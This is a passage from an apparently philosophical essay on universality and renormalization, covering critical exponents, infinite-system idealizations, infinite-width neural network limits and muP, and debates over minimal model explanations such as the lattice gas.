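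Levelt Sengers and colleagues explain that the fluids' value of 0.35 was too high because it came from measurements within 5% of the critical temperature, where irrelevant parameters still have an effect. The six-loop exponents imply that the largest such effect shrinks roughly as ε^0.52, so it is about 26 times larger at 5% from the critical temperature than at 0.01%. Experimenters who got much closer, with a thermostat stable to 20 millionths of a degree, found exponents near the Ising values. Levelt Sengers and colleagues also say that experiments on superfluid helium can measure only ν and the specific-heat exponent, so the 0.359 in the table can't be a direct measurement of helium's order parameter.

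Helium can also belong to two classes, because the class depends on the transition as well as the substance. Besides its superfluid transition, helium has an ordinary liquid–vapour critical point at about 5.2 K, where it behaves like the other fluids, and it was one of the five on the 1977 curve. If we assigned the superfluid transition to the Ising class, we would get its exponent wrong, even if we could explain that class perfectly.

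Batterman's mistake about helium doesn't undermine his account of universality, because his own criterion, the symmetry of the order parameter, separates the two transitions. But it does show that similar exponents are weak evidence of a shared class. A better test is to vary something that ought to be irrelevant. Helium becomes superfluid at a range of pressures, and the exponents should be the same at all of them. At first they seemed to differ, but Guenter Ahlers of Bell Labs removed most of the discrepancies by reanalysing the data with corrections for irrelevant parameters. This supports the theory, but less strongly than if the raw data had agreed, because he took the form of the corrections from the theory itself.

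Theory and experiment still disagree slightly about helium. *Carving out OPE space and precise O(2) model critical exponents* (2019) describes a 1992 experiment on the Space Shuttle Columbia, where near-weightlessness let researchers reach an ε of about 5 × 10⁻⁹. They found ν = 0.6709 ± 0.0001. *New Developments in the Numerical Conformal Bootstrap* (2023) reports a calculated value of 0.671754, with a similar uncertainty, and concludes that the calculation rules out the measurement. That conclusion holds only if helium is in the same class as the mathematical model used in the calculation, which has a two-component order parameter. An error in the experiment or its analysis seems much more likely than a mistake about helium's symmetry, but we can't determine which it is from the calculation alone.

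### Does only one version of renormalization explain?

Physicists use renormalization in two forms. The real-space form is the blocking of spins. The field-theoretic form starts from a smooth field φ, the order parameter averaged over small regions, and a formula for its energy named after Landau, Ginzburg and Wilson:

H = ∫ dᵈx [½ζ²|∇φ|² + ½θ|φ|² + (1/4!)η|φ|⁴]

Here d is the number of dimensions, and ζ, θ and η are constants, with θ depending on the temperature. The first term raises the energy when φ changes abruptly. The formula contains only even powers of φ because up and down are equivalent in a magnet, so φ and −φ must have the same energy.

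Building on Mainwood's *Is More Different?* (2006), the philosopher Alexander Franklin argues that the field-theoretic form explains universality and the real-space form does not. Mainwood worried that the real-space form uses energy formulas that are not renormalizable, which roughly means that they need endlessly many correction terms. Franklin doubts that real-space calculations can show that different systems behave alike. His doubt has some basis, because blocking a grid creates new interactions at each step, and physicists usually have to drop most of them to continue. A calculation for one grid therefore guarantees little about another.

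The field-theoretic form lets us treat all the possible terms at once. Near the simplest fixed point, where φ fluctuates freely, enlarging the scale by a factor of b multiplies the coefficient of φᵐ by b^(d − m(d−2)/2). In three dimensions, the power of b is 2 for φ², 1 for φ⁴, 0 for φ⁶ and negative for every higher even power. The effects of those higher powers therefore fade as the scale grows, however many of them we add to the energy formula. As with the cumulants, a single expression covers infinitely many details.

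Batterman replies that the field-theoretic form assumes universality instead of explaining it. The field φ is an average over many atoms, so the formula has lost the differences between nickel and iron before the calculation starts. The physicist also chooses the dimension and, by leaving out odd powers, the symmetry, so the calculation can't explain why those are the features that matter. Batterman cites Fisher's remark that relating such formulas to the atoms may be a job for "separate studies", and he thinks real-space methods do that job. He calls it a myth that there are two kinds of renormalization explanation.

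Morita (2026), in *Universality as Presupposed and Recovered Simplicity*, makes a similar distinction between critical phenomena and the ideal gas law. Many gases obey the same law relating pressure, volume and temperature, but we derive it by assuming that molecules have no size and don't attract one another. Renormalization instead starts from varied systems and works out which of their differences we can neglect. On Batterman's view, the field-theoretic calculation taken alone is closer to the derivation of the ideal gas law.

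Batterman is right that something has to connect the atoms to φ, as the example of fluids shows. Liquid and vapour are not symmetric. On Guggenheim's curve, the average of their densities rises by three-quarters of a percent of the critical density for each percent the fluid cools below its critical temperature. Nothing in the molecules guarantees that we can leave out the odd powers of φ. In 1972 John Hubbard and Peter Schofield showed that this asymmetry doesn't affect the leading behaviour near the critical point. Until someone had shown this, applying the formula to fluids was partly a guess.

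The reply also doesn't resolve Franklin's doubt, because Batterman himself describes the real-space results as demonstrations "in principle". A full explanation would go from the atoms to the field and from the field to the exponent, and each form of renormalization is stronger on one of these steps. The central limit theorem doesn't have this problem, because the calculation goes all the way from the coin tosses to the bell curve.

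## Does the explanation need an infinitely large system?

Standard renormalization describes infinite systems, because only an infinite grid can have an infinite correlation length, but a kettle of water and a neural network are both finite. Some philosophers have concluded that an account of finitely many molecules can't explain phase transitions, while others think we can leave out the infinite system and still explain them just as well.

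### Why finite systems have no sharp transitions

In a simple model of a magnet, all N spins point up or all point down. In a magnetic field of strength h, in suitable units, these two states have probabilities proportional to e^(Nh) and e^(−Nh). The average magnetization per spin is therefore tanh(Nh), a smooth curve for every finite N. With ten spins, it climbs from −0.76 to 0.76 as h goes from −0.1 to 0.1. With 10²³ spins, it makes the same climb between −10⁻²³ and 10⁻²³, which is too steep to distinguish from a jump with any instrument. A true jump from −1 to 1 exists only in the limit N → ∞.

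*Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions* (Butterfield and Bouatta, 2011) gives the general argument that phase transitions require an infinite system. Statistical mechanics assigns a system a partition function Z, the sum of e^(−energy/kT) over all its states, and a free energy, −kT ln Z, whose derivatives give quantities such as magnetization. Physicists represent a phase transition as a point where the free energy is not analytic, meaning that no power series reproduces it around that point. If the system has finitely many parts, Z is normally an analytic function of temperature and field, and so is its logarithm, so the free energy has no such point. The argument isn't a rigorous theorem, and Butterfield and Bouatta note that some physicists have defined phase transitions without the infinite limit. The need for infinite systems wasn't obvious at first, and Hendrik Kramers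 put the question to a vote at a physics meeting in 1937.

The theory of Yang and Lee shows how a finite system can come close to a transition. The logarithm of Z is undefined where Z is zero. In a finite system, Z is never zero at a real value of the field, but it does have zeros at complex values. For the magnet above, Z is 2cosh(Nh), and its nearest zeros lie at a distance π/(2N) from h = 0, which is 0.16 for ten spins and about 10⁻²³ for 10²³ spins. The zeros reach the real axis only in the limit of infinite N. Lavis, Kühn and Frigg (2021), in *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite*, argue that large finite systems represent phase transitions correctly, as "incipient singularities".

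### Why the correlation length must diverge

Blocking by a factor of b divides the correlation length ξ by b. Blocking leaves a fixed point unchanged, so ξ at a fixed point must satisfy ξ = ξ/b, which holds only if ξ is zero or infinite. The correlation length is zero, for example, in a magnet so hot that its spins are independent, and it is infinite at the fixed point that governs a critical point.

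We can block a finite system only a limited number of times. A litre of water is about 300 million molecules across, so after about 18 blockings by a factor of three only one block remains. Batterman concludes that the infinite idealization is "necessary" for locating fixed points, because we must be able to repeat the transformation without end. He still thinks the explanation applies to finite systems. A real fluid near its critical point starts close to a critical system, and we can understand its behaviour from how descriptions move near the fixed point.

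We can check this with the Ising exponents. Five blockings multiply ε by about 6,000 and almost eliminate the irrelevant parameters. If a fluid starts one part in 10,000 from its critical temperature, this is enough to carry it out of the neighbourhood of the fixed point. A litre of fluid allows 18 blockings, and the explanation used only five. The correlation length at that temperature is very roughly 300 molecular spacings, so the walls of the container hardly matter. They would start to matter at about one part in 10¹³, far closer than the helium experiment on the Space Shuttle got to its own transition.

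Finding a fixed point doesn't require endless repetition either. Consider a ring of N spins in which neighbours interact with strength K, the interaction energy divided by the temperature. If we sum over the two possible directions of every second spin, the remaining spins interact with a new strength K′, where e^(2K′) = cosh 2K. This formula doesn't contain N, and it is exact for a ring of eight spins or a thousand. Repeating this step from K = 1 gives 0.66, then 0.35, then 0.11. Setting K′ equal to K gives the fixed points directly. They are K = 0 (infinite temperature) and K = ∞ (zero temperature), so the ring has no phase transition in between. In two or three dimensions the formulas are only approximate, but physicists can still solve for the fixed point.

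So Batterman is right that the fixed point describes an infinite system, but if he means that we need an infinite system to find it, his claim is too strong.

### Limits of properties and limits of systems

In *Approximation and Idealization*, Norton (2012) distinguishes two ways of using an infinite limit. An approximation, in his terms, is an inexact description of the system we are studying. An idealization is a different system, real or fictitious, some of whose properties inexactly describe the one we are studying. We can take the limit of a property, such as the magnetization curve, as the number of molecules grows, or we can posit an infinite system and ask what its properties are.

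As a system grows, the limit of its properties can differ from the properties of the infinite system. Suppose we stretch a sphere of radius 1 into a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends. As the capsule gets longer, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 2, which is also the ratio for an infinite cylinder. If we stretch the sphere into an ellipsoid instead, it also becomes an infinite cylinder in the limit, but its ratio approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. The limiting ratio therefore describes a long ellipsoid well, but the infinite cylinder does not. If we enlarge the sphere equally in every direction, the ratio approaches zero, but there is no infinite sphere, because its surface would have to be infinitely far from its centre and no point is.

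Norton argues that renormalization uses only the limits of properties. Each blocking step reduces the number of components and must leave the partition function unchanged. With infinitely many components, the partition function is zero or infinite, so requiring it to stay the same is uninformative. The descriptions that renormalization transforms must therefore belong to finite systems. Critical points appear only on the boundary of the diagram, as "mathematical pegs on which to hang limit properties".

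The ring of spins supports Norton on how we derive the transformation, since we get the formula by summing over finitely many spins. It also shows why the dispute is hard to settle, because the formula does not contain N and we can read it as describing either arbitrarily long finite rings or an infinite one. Both readings give the same predictions, so I see no reason to posit an infinite magnet to explain a finite one.

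Norton adds that an infinite system can gain energy without any source. He describes an endless row of equal masses joined by springs, all at rest at time zero. The equations of motion have a solution in which the masses start to move although nothing disturbs them. If masses 1 and 2 both move by e^(−1/t)/t, which is zero at t = 0 along with all its derivatives, the equation for mass 2 determines how mass 3 must move, the equation for mass 3 determines the motion of mass 4, and so on. The row must be infinite because the last mass in a finite row would have no further neighbour to push it as the solution requires.

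This example doesn't show that the infinite Ising grid is defective, because it concerns motion over time, while a critical exponent describes averages in equilibrium. Norton concludes more cautiously that we don't generally know whether the infinite system shares the limiting properties, and that if it does, we learn nothing from it that we didn't already know from those properties.

Butterfield (2011), in *Less is Different*, gives the infinite limit a larger role. He calls behaviour emergent if it is novel and robust compared with, for example, the behaviour of a system's components, and he argues that such behaviour can still follow from the theory of the components. We deduce it by taking the limit, and we can't deduce its strict form at finite N. But a weaker version already appears at finite N, and he holds that only this version is physically real. In the magnet above, the weaker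 version is the very steep climb at N = 10²³, which becomes a strict jump only at N = ∞.

In Fraser's summary, Butterfield and Norton both hold that the infinite limit succeeds because of features that infinite systems share with large finite ones. This answers the philosophers who take the limit as evidence against reduction. *Confusions over Reduction and Emergence* adds that the two sides are often comparing different things. One side claims that thermodynamics reduces to statistical mechanics, the other that many-component behaviour emerges from few-component behaviour, and both claims can be true of the same magnet.

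Batterman still has a point about the universality class. Very close to the critical temperature, each finite sample's curve rounds off in its own way, so two samples share an exact exponent only in the limit of infinite size. Rice (2020), in *Universality and Modeling Limiting Behaviors*, likewise notes that members of a universality class sometimes behave alike only in their large-scale limits. To apply the shared result to a particular finite system, we therefore need to know how quickly such systems approach the limit.

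### Infinitely wide networks

The width of a neural network is the number of units in each layer. A network with one layer of N units and random starting weights has the output f(x) = (1/√N) Σ aᵢφ(wᵢ·x) for an input x, where wᵢ are the weights into unit i, aᵢ is the weight out of it, and φ replaces negative values with zero. This is a sum of N independent random terms divided by √N, so the central limit theorem applies just as it did to the coin tosses. As N grows, the outputs for any set of inputs approach a joint bell-curve distribution. Such a random function is called a Gaussian process, and when its mean is zero, the covariances between outputs determine it completely.

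For a single input, we can measure how far a network of width N is from this limit by the excess kurtosis of its output. This is 15/N if the weights follow a bell curve, and 3/N if each outgoing weight is instead +1 or −1 with equal probability. The two networks have the same limit, but at a width of 1,000 their excess kurtoses are 0.015 and 0.003.

Depth makes the correction larger because each layer multiplies the scale of the activity by a random factor near 1, and these factors compound. With L layers of N units and Gaussian weights scaled to keep the average squared activity constant, the excess kurtosis is 3[(1 + 5/N)ᴸ − 1], or about 15L/N when L is much smaller than N.

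| Width N | Layers L | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.015 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1.9 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.15 |

The result also depends on how we take the limit. If the width goes to infinity first, the correction vanishes at any depth. If the depth goes to infinity first, the correction grows without bound. If both grow in a fixed ratio r = L/N, it approaches 3(e^(5r) − 1). So large networks don't all resemble a single infinite network, much as Norton's stretched sphere could approach different ratios. Simon and colleagues list the ratio of width to depth among the quantities that have to stay fixed in such joint limits, at least for networks without residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output. Networks with residual connections have a stable infinite-depth limit if we shrink each layer's contribution. But the two ways to shrink it lead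 transformers to different solutions, and it isn't yet clear which matters more.

More generally, finite-width corrections form a series in 1/N. In *Criticality in Neural Network Function Space through Wilsonian Fixed Points and Finite-Width Corrections*, Howard, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write the average of a product of n outputs schematically as G∞ + G₁/N + G₂/N² + …, where G∞ is the Gaussian-process value. They propose treating the Gaussian process as a fixed point and the corrections as perturbations, some of which might be relevant. For the one-layer random network, treating the Gaussian process as a fixed point amounts to the central limit theorem. Extending this to trained networks is harder because it requires a renormalization step that describes how training changes the corrections.

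### Two limits for the same network

Training makes the choice of limit matter even more. In the formula above, a training step of ordinary size changes each unit's weights by order 1/√N. The N small changes add up to a change of order 1 in the output, but each unit computes almost what it computed at the start. In this "lazy regime", training becomes a form of linear regression, which makes the mathematics tractable. But networks in this limit don't learn new features, so the limit can't explain why trained networks learn similar features.

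If we divide the output by N instead of √N, and raise the learning rate to match, each unit has to change by an amount of order 1 to produce the same change in the output. This is the rich regime, where the units' activity adapts to the data. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network of 200 units learns to imitate a smaller one. With the output multiplied by 0.1, the weights grew and lined up with the smaller network's weights. With the output multiplied by 30, they barely moved, even though the loss fell. Both runs used the same width, so width alone doesn't determine which infinite-width limit describes a network.

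Many theorists nonetheless believe that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones, as a computer's grid approximates a smooth fluid. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis. It implies that finite size typically makes performance worse while saving computation, and they say that a general benefit that only finite size can provide would falsify it. Howard and colleagues suggest that finite-width corrections may be a source of networks' expressive power, which would falsify the hypothesis if no infinite network could get the same benefit.

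### Tuning a narrow network to train a wide one

The infinite-width limit has one widely cited practical success, which concerns choosing the learning rate, η, for a large network. Trying many values on the large network takes a lot of compute, so engineers would rather find the best value on a narrow network and reuse it.

With the usual settings, networks of different widths do not train alike. Suppose the output is Σ aᵢhᵢ, where hᵢ is the activity of unit i. A gradient step changes each aᵢ in proportion to ηhᵢ, so the output changes in proportion to η Σ hᵢ², which grows with the number of units. At the same learning rate, a network eight times wider changes its output about eight times as much in one step, and may overshoot.

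Greg Yang and his colleagues wrote quantities such as the learning rate in the form η = η₀ × widthᶜ and worked out which exponents c keep training both stable and non-trivial as the width goes to infinity. Under any such choice, the network's features either stay frozen or evolve during training, and the maximal-update parameterization, or μP, is the choice that lets them evolve. If the theory is right, the best η₀ should settle to a constant as networks get wider. Yang's group tested this in 2022 on transformers of different widths trained on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. The best learning rate fell with width under the standard parameterization but stayed nearly constant under μP, so a value tuned on a narrow model also worked for a wide one.

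The test supports the scaling rule, but the limit alone doesn't explain why transfer works at the widths people use. The best η₀ approaches a constant as width grows, but in a network of a few hundred units it could still be 1% or 50% away from that constant. The theory also assumes that width grows while the amount of data stays fixed, whereas engineers train networks whose width is far smaller than the number of training examples. Simon and colleagues therefore say that the asymptotic theory does not fully account for the method's success, and that its usefulness depends on how quickly the best settings stabilize with width.

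They cite later work by Noci and co-authors in 2024, and by Ghosh and co-authors and by Hayou in 2025, as steps towards closing this gap. This work provides evidence that, under μP, a few spectral statistics (summaries of the eigenvalues of matrices associated with the network) settle rapidly as width grows and approximately govern the best settings. An explanation along these lines would need no infinite network. The learning rate would depend on quantities that narrow and wide networks already share, and engineers could check this by measuring those quantities at the widths they intend to use.

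## Does a minimal model explain by what it shares with real systems?

Engineers who tune a narrow network before training a wide one are using a stand-in of the same kind. Physicists sometimes use stand-ins that hardly resemble what they study. Nigel Goldenfeld, a physicist, calls such a stand-in a minimal model, the one that "most economically caricatures the essential physics". Batterman and Rice (2014) argue in *Minimal Model Explanations* that a minimal model explains real systems because it belongs to the same universality class as they do, and because we can show why the differences between them don't matter. They deny that it explains by resembling those systems.

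### Water on a grid

Their main example is the lattice gas, a model of a flowing fluid. *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation* (Povich, 2016) describes its rules. Particles sit on a hexagonal grid, where each point has six neighbours, and each particle faces one of the six. At every step, each particle moves to the next point in its direction. When particles meet and their momenta add up to zero, each of them turns by 60°. For example, two particles that meet head-on, travelling at 0° and 180°, leave at 60° and 240°, so there are still two particles and their total momentum is still zero.

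The lattice gas leaves out the attraction between water molecules, their tumbling and their many different speeds. Yet its motion, averaged over thousands of particles and steps, looks very much like that of a real fluid. As McKenna notes in *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, the model reproduces the parabolic profile of smooth flow through a pipe, in which the fluid moves fastest along the centre line and at three-quarters of that speed halfway to the wall.

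Batterman and Rice list three features that the lattice gas shares with ordinary fluids. Each particle influences only its near neighbours (locality). Collisions preserve the number of particles and their total momentum (conservation). The fluid has no preferred direction (symmetry).

We can see how far these features go by calculating the flow in a channel between two flat walls a distance W apart. Let u be the average speed along the channel at a distance y from one wall, and let a constant push G on each unit of volume keep the fluid moving. Particles that cross from one layer to the next carry forward momentum at a rate Π. In steady flow, the momentum that the push adds to a layer must leave through its sides, so conservation gives dΠ/dy = G. Locality means that Π depends only on how the speed varies close by. By symmetry, neighbouring layers with the same speed exchange no net momentum,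 and reversing the difference in speed reverses the transfer. For slow flow, the simplest formula that meets these conditions is Π = −η du/dy, where the constant η is the viscosity. Since the fluid is at rest at both walls, u = Gy(W − y)/(2η), which is a parabola.

Honey is thousands of times more viscous than water, so it flows thousands of times more slowly under the same push. But if we divide each fluid's speed by its top speed, η and G cancel, and honey, water and the lattice gas all follow the same curve, 4(y/W)(1 − y/W). The differences between their molecules affect this flow only through η, just as the differences between steel and pine affect buckling only through E.

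Physicists tried a square grid before the hexagonal one, and it does not produce the parabola. Particles on a square grid move in four directions, and a head-on pair turns by 90°. A particle moving along a row leaves it only in a head-on collision, and the colliding pair has no net momentum, so collisions can't change the total momentum along the row. The push would keep speeding up the middle rows, and the walls could not slow them down. Yet the particles still interact only with their neighbours, and their collisions still conserve number and momentum.

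### What a list of shared features leaves open

Batterman and Rice accept that the lattice gas and water have features in common, but they object to what they call common-features accounts, on which a model explains because it accurately represents the relevant features of the real system. Depending on the account, these features may be mechanisms, causes, difference-makers (as in Strevens's theory) or mathematical structures (as in the philosopher Christopher Pincock's account). Batterman and Rice argue that citing only locality, conservation and symmetry leaves open why the flow needs these features, why the remaining details don't matter, and why such different fluids share them.

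They answer all three questions by applying renormalization to every possible fluid, real or invented. The details that disappear don't matter, and the features that every fluid in the class keeps are necessary for the flow. We learn what the fluids have in common as a by-product. On this view, a minimal model can be as unrealistic as we like in other respects, provided we have shown that it is in the class.

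Batterman and Rice make the same claim about a model from biology. In 1930 R. A. Fisher explained why so many species have about as many males as females. Every animal in the next generation has one father and one mother, so if males are scarce, each male has more offspring on average than each female. Parents with an inherited tendency to have sons then have more grandchildren, and the tendency spreads until males are no longer scarce. If a son costs C_M to raise and a daughter C_F, parents gain no advantage from favoring either sex once parents as a whole spend the same on each, so the proportion of daughters settles at C_M/(C_M + C_F). This is one half when the costs are equal and two-thirds when a son costs twice as much. Fisher's model omits mating habits and nearly everything else that distinguishes a sheep from a mule deer. Batterman and Rice say that the populations share a feature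 they call linear substitution cost, which Povich takes to mean that sons and daughters cost the same on average. But as Rodriguez points out, nobody has yet applied anything like renormalization to this model, so the comparison with phase transitions is so far only an analogy.

### Does water explain the lattice gas?

Lange (2015), in *On “Minimal Model Explanations”*, objects that being in the same class is a symmetrical relation. If the lattice gas explains water's behaviour because both are in one class, then water should explain the lattice gas's behaviour for the same reason. But scientists don't explain a simple model's behaviour by pointing to a complicated fluid. Lange explains the asymmetry, in a passage that Rodriguez quotes, by saying that a minimal model "isolates the common features' contribution", because it has the shared features without the complications of the real system.

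McKenna replies that Lange has mistaken what Batterman and Rice want to explain, which is a pattern, the agreement among many different fluids. The lattice gas is one of the systems in that pattern, so it and water don't explain each other.

This answers the objection. The channel calculation works this way, since the parabola follows for anything that meets the conditions, and the premises mention neither water nor the lattice gas. But Batterman and Rice's own summary describes the models as explanatory, whereas on McKenna's version the explanation comes from the argument about the whole class. We could remove the lattice gas from the channel calculation without weakening the explanation.

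The model is still useful for prediction. Once we know that it is in the class, we can run it to find out how a fluid will flow round an obstacle for which nobody has a formula. Lange's asymmetry holds for explanation but not for this use, because engineers also put real objects in wind tunnels to find out what the equations of flow imply.

### Is a shared fixed point a shared feature?

Lange also argues that Batterman and Rice's proposal risks becoming the kind of account they reject. If water and the lattice gas behave alike because renormalization takes both to the same fixed point, then going to that fixed point is a feature they share.

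McKenna replies that Batterman and Rice define a common-features account more narrowly, as one that gives the same answer to the questions of how accurate a model must be to explain and what makes it explanatory. Flowing to a certain fixed point might help make a model explanatory, but we still wouldn't know what the model has to get right. McKenna adds that this feature explains nothing unless we also know how the renormalization procedure removes the other details.

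McKenna's reply protects the definition, but Lange still has a strong case, because for critical phenomena we know what a model has to get right. The two-dimensional Ising model has a different β from a fluid at its liquid–vapour critical point, so it can't stand in for the fluid. The three-dimensional version can, because it has the right dimension and the right kind of order parameter. A model therefore has to be accurate about a few features to belong to the fluid's universality class. Batterman and Rice could accept this and still say that accuracy isn't what makes the model explanatory, but then they and Lange would disagree only about how much of the explanation to credit to that accuracy.

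Citing class membership alone would be no better. Rice defines a class as a set of systems that behave similarly despite their differences, so saying that water and the lattice gas behave alike because they are in the same class only repeats that they behave alike. Membership can explain the behaviour only if we establish membership in some other way, for example by working out where renormalization takes each system.

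### Where can an explanation stop?

Lange's remaining objection is to the demand that we explain why fluids share their common features. He thinks a symmetry can explain how a fluid flows even if we can't say why the symmetry holds. Povich independently makes a similar point. If shared features can't explain anything until we have explained them, the same must be true of whatever explains them, and so on without end. Batterman and Rice need to give a reason for stopping where they do.

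McKenna replies that until we can answer the three questions, we can use the lattice gas to predict or investigate how a fluid behaves, but not to explain why it behaves that way, since the match between them might be a coincidence.

He is right on the question of why the other details don't matter. Someone who has only seen a lattice gas produce a parabola has little reason to expect the gas to match water in a bent pipe, and the same goes for simplified models of how neural networks learn. But his reply doesn't help explain why different fluids share the features. We can derive the parabola for any fluid that has no preferred direction without knowing why water has none. Lange's objection succeeds on the question it was aimed at, which is why fluids share these features.

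Povich doubts that renormalization could answer this question anyway. Liquid crystals often contain rod-shaped molecules that line up and give the liquid a preferred direction, so the ordinary equations of fluid flow don't describe it accurately without extra terms for the alignment. To find out why a liquid crystal has a preferred direction and water doesn't, we have to study their molecules. Similarly, renormalization can't explain why sons and daughters take equal resources to raise in sheep but not in bees.

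### Showing that a detail is irrelevant, and showing why

Povich also argues that renormalization shows only that certain details are irrelevant, not why. Saying that the same behaviour results whatever the details are only restates that they are irrelevant. He illustrates the difference with the cerebellum, which has more neurons than the cerebral cortex but appears to be irrelevant to consciousness. We can know that it is irrelevant without knowing why.

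The criticism is fair if we know only that many systems reach the same fixed point. It is much weaker if we also have the calculation, which shows why each detail doesn't matter, as the coin-toss calculation did for skewness. We can do the same for fluid flow. Locality and symmetry allow Π to include another term, proportional to d³u/dy³. In the channel this term is zero, because the velocity profile is a parabola and its third derivative is zero. In flow round an obstacle of width W, the term is smaller than the viscous term by a factor of about (a/W)², where a is the average distance a particle travels between collisions. If the obstacle is a thousand times wider than a, the extra term contributes about a millionth as much as the viscous term, so even a tenfold difference in it between two fluids would have no visible effect on their flow. Povich concedes in a footnote that, for the lattice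 gas, the line between showing that a detail is irrelevant and showing why seems blurry.

He also argues that a model can explain a behaviour without showing why different systems share the relevant features or why other details don't matter. Apples, tomatoes and bowling balls all roll down a slope because they are roughly spherical. A model that represents them as spheres explains why they roll, and we don't have to investigate why colour makes no difference or why such different things are all round.

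This is persuasive if we ask only why the balls all roll, but roundness isn't enough to explain why a heavy solid ball and a light one reach the bottom together. A solid sphere that rolls without slipping down a slope of angle θ accelerates at (5/7)g sin θ, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A hollow ball with a thin shell is just as round, but it accelerates at only (3/5)g sin θ and falls behind. To explain why the solid balls arrive together, we have to write down the equation of motion and see that mass and radius cancel, which also explains why they don't matter. Most claims of universality in physics are about numbers and curves, so they are closer to the question of how fast the balls roll.

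Rice (2022), replying to critics of his book *Leveraging Distortions*, limits the demand in a similar way. He thinks an ordinary explanation only has to show that certain features make no difference, and it only has to cover features that are important in the context. An explanation of universality has to show why the differences between systems are irrelevant, because it is meant to explain why a pattern is stable. On this view, Povich's rolling fruit doesn't count against Batterman and Rice, because the question about it calls only for an ordinary explanation.

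### A broader common-features account

Povich thinks that a common-features account can do everything Batterman and Rice want. In his version, the generalized ontic conception, we explain something by accurately representing what it depends on, causally or not, so that we can say what would have happened if things had been different. In his view, the lattice gas explains how fluids flow because it represents locality, conservation and symmetry, and because we know that only these features are relevant. Scientists find this out through renormalization, which Povich doesn't regard as a separate kind of explanation.

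His account deals well with the cases above. With it, we can say what would happen if the molecules lined up or if the grid were square. It also removes Lange's worry about asymmetry, since we use the model to represent the fluid and not the other way round.

But this account depends heavily on the word "alone", because knowing that only three features are relevant means knowing that every other detail is irrelevant, which is most of what Batterman and Rice asked for. The remaining dispute is whether the reason for the irrelevance is part of the explanation or only evidence for it. Povich's own standard seems to favour including the reason, because he holds that an explanation is better the more what-if questions it lets us answer. From the calculation, but not from the list of features, we can work out that if the obstacle were only ten times as wide as the distance between collisions, the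 extra term would have an effect of about 1%.

### A magnet that stands in for a fluid

The lattice gas is a fairly easy case for common-features accounts because, like a real fluid, it is a collection of particles that move and collide. The Ising model is harder because it began as a model of magnets, yet physicists also use it to calculate the critical exponents of fluids and alloys. Rodriguez thinks this makes the explanation of critical phenomena unusual, and he compares it with two explanations that nobody finds strange.

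Physicists explain the ideal gas law by representing the molecules of any gas as free particles with a certain mass and spin, and showing that mass and spin drop out of the law when the gas is dilute. This works because the parts of the model resemble the parts of the gas, which Rodriguez calls a constitutive analogy. A different kind of analogy explains why so many things oscillate in the same way. A weight on a spring and a circuit with a coil and a capacitor obey equations of the same form, with voltage in place of force, inductance in place of mass and current in place of velocity. This is a formal analogy, and it does not imply that the parts of the two systems are alike.

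Rodriguez argues that the explanation of critical phenomena combines the two. Physicists start from the Ising model as a crude picture of the atoms in a magnet, with a particular interaction strength and grid layout. They then use renormalization to show that neither affects the exponents, so they can apply the same exponents to a fluid just by matching its density to the magnetization. Rodriguez calls this an "explicative loop", because a theory of the microscopic parts gives the reason for ignoring them.

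He partly agrees with Lange. If we take the universality class for granted, we need only cite the dimension and the order parameter that xenon shares with the Ising model to explain why xenon has a β of about 0.33. But we need renormalization to explain why every system with that dimension and that kind of order parameter has the same exponents. This is Batterman's distinction between the single-case question and the pattern question.

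Rodriguez also gives two reasons why Lange's account fails for the pattern question. First, the Ising model has features besides its dimension and order parameter, and the renormalization calculation has to start from them, even though they drop out at the end. Second, physicists have no rule for identifying a new system's order parameter in advance, so they can't start by picking out the shared features.

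Neither reason is decisive. The calculation needs some strength of interaction to start from, but no particular one. Magnets and fluids do have to share short-range interactions between their parts, and Lange could count that as another common feature. The difficulty of finding the order parameter is a fact about how physicists discover the explanation, and the common features could still explain the exponents once someone has found them.

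The step from magnets to fluids may also be less formal than Rodriguez suggests. In 1952 Lee and Yang read an up arrow as a small cell containing a molecule and a down arrow as an empty cell, which makes the Ising model a crude model of a fluid. For an alloy, up and down can stand for the two kinds of atom. So the model's parts slightly resemble those of all three systems. Rodriguez could answer that the resemblance is very poor, and that we need renormalization to learn that it is good enough. That seems right, and it doesn't depend on the analogy being purely formal.

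### Models that distort what matters

On a common-features account, a model can be wrong about irrelevant details as long as it is right about the relevant ones. Rice (2018), in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, rejects this division. He argues that idealized models distort their targets as a whole, so we can't separate out the false parts and show that they are harmless. We can still justify a model by showing that it is in the same universality class as the real system. In his 2022 reply he adds that many models distort the difference-making features too. He also says that the moving, colliding particles of the lattice gas play almost no role in the explanation, because radically different entities would have produced the same patterns.

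The symmetry of the lattice gas gives Rice some support. Water has no preferred direction, but the grid has six. The averaged flow has none, because six directions are enough to make the viscosity the same in every direction, and four are not. So the particles lack one of the features that the model is supposed to share with water, and only the flow as a whole has it. Povich could reasonably reply that the relevant feature was always the symmetry of the flow. But then the shared feature is a large-scale result, and we need a calculation to know that a hexagonal grid produces it.

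Rice is less convincing on how to tell which class a model belongs to. The philosopher Jennifer Jhun asked him about two models of lifetime income. One multiplies a person's years of education by a constant, and the other adds a second term for the parents' years of education. Rice says the answer depends on the pattern we want to explain. If the parents' education makes no significant difference to the pattern, the two models are probably in the same class. If it does, the model with the extra term is probably in the same class as the real cases and the simpler one isn't. This is sensible, and it fits the fact that helium belongs to different classes at its two transitions. But Rice concedes a good deal to Lange here, because we have to find out which features make a difference before we can say which class a model is in, so membership can't replace those features in the explanation.

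## Is a universality explanation non-causal, or a causal explanation with the details left out?

Universality explanations leave out many causes. Collisions between molecules carry momentum across a stream of water, but the derivation of the stream's parabolic velocity profile doesn't describe them. Philosophers disagree about whether such a derivation still explains by citing causes. The answer affects what a theorist of neural networks should look for, since a mathematical argument might explain why networks behave alike without anyone tracing the causes.

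People in this debate mostly use an everyday notion of causation. A cause is an event, or a kind of event, that happens before its effect, and the effect depends on the cause but not vice versa. Striking a match causes a fire in this sense.

### Leaving out causes

Batterman's original argument assumes that a causal explanation describes in detail the mechanism that produced an event. Renormalization explains by discarding such details, so he concludes that its explanations aren't causal.

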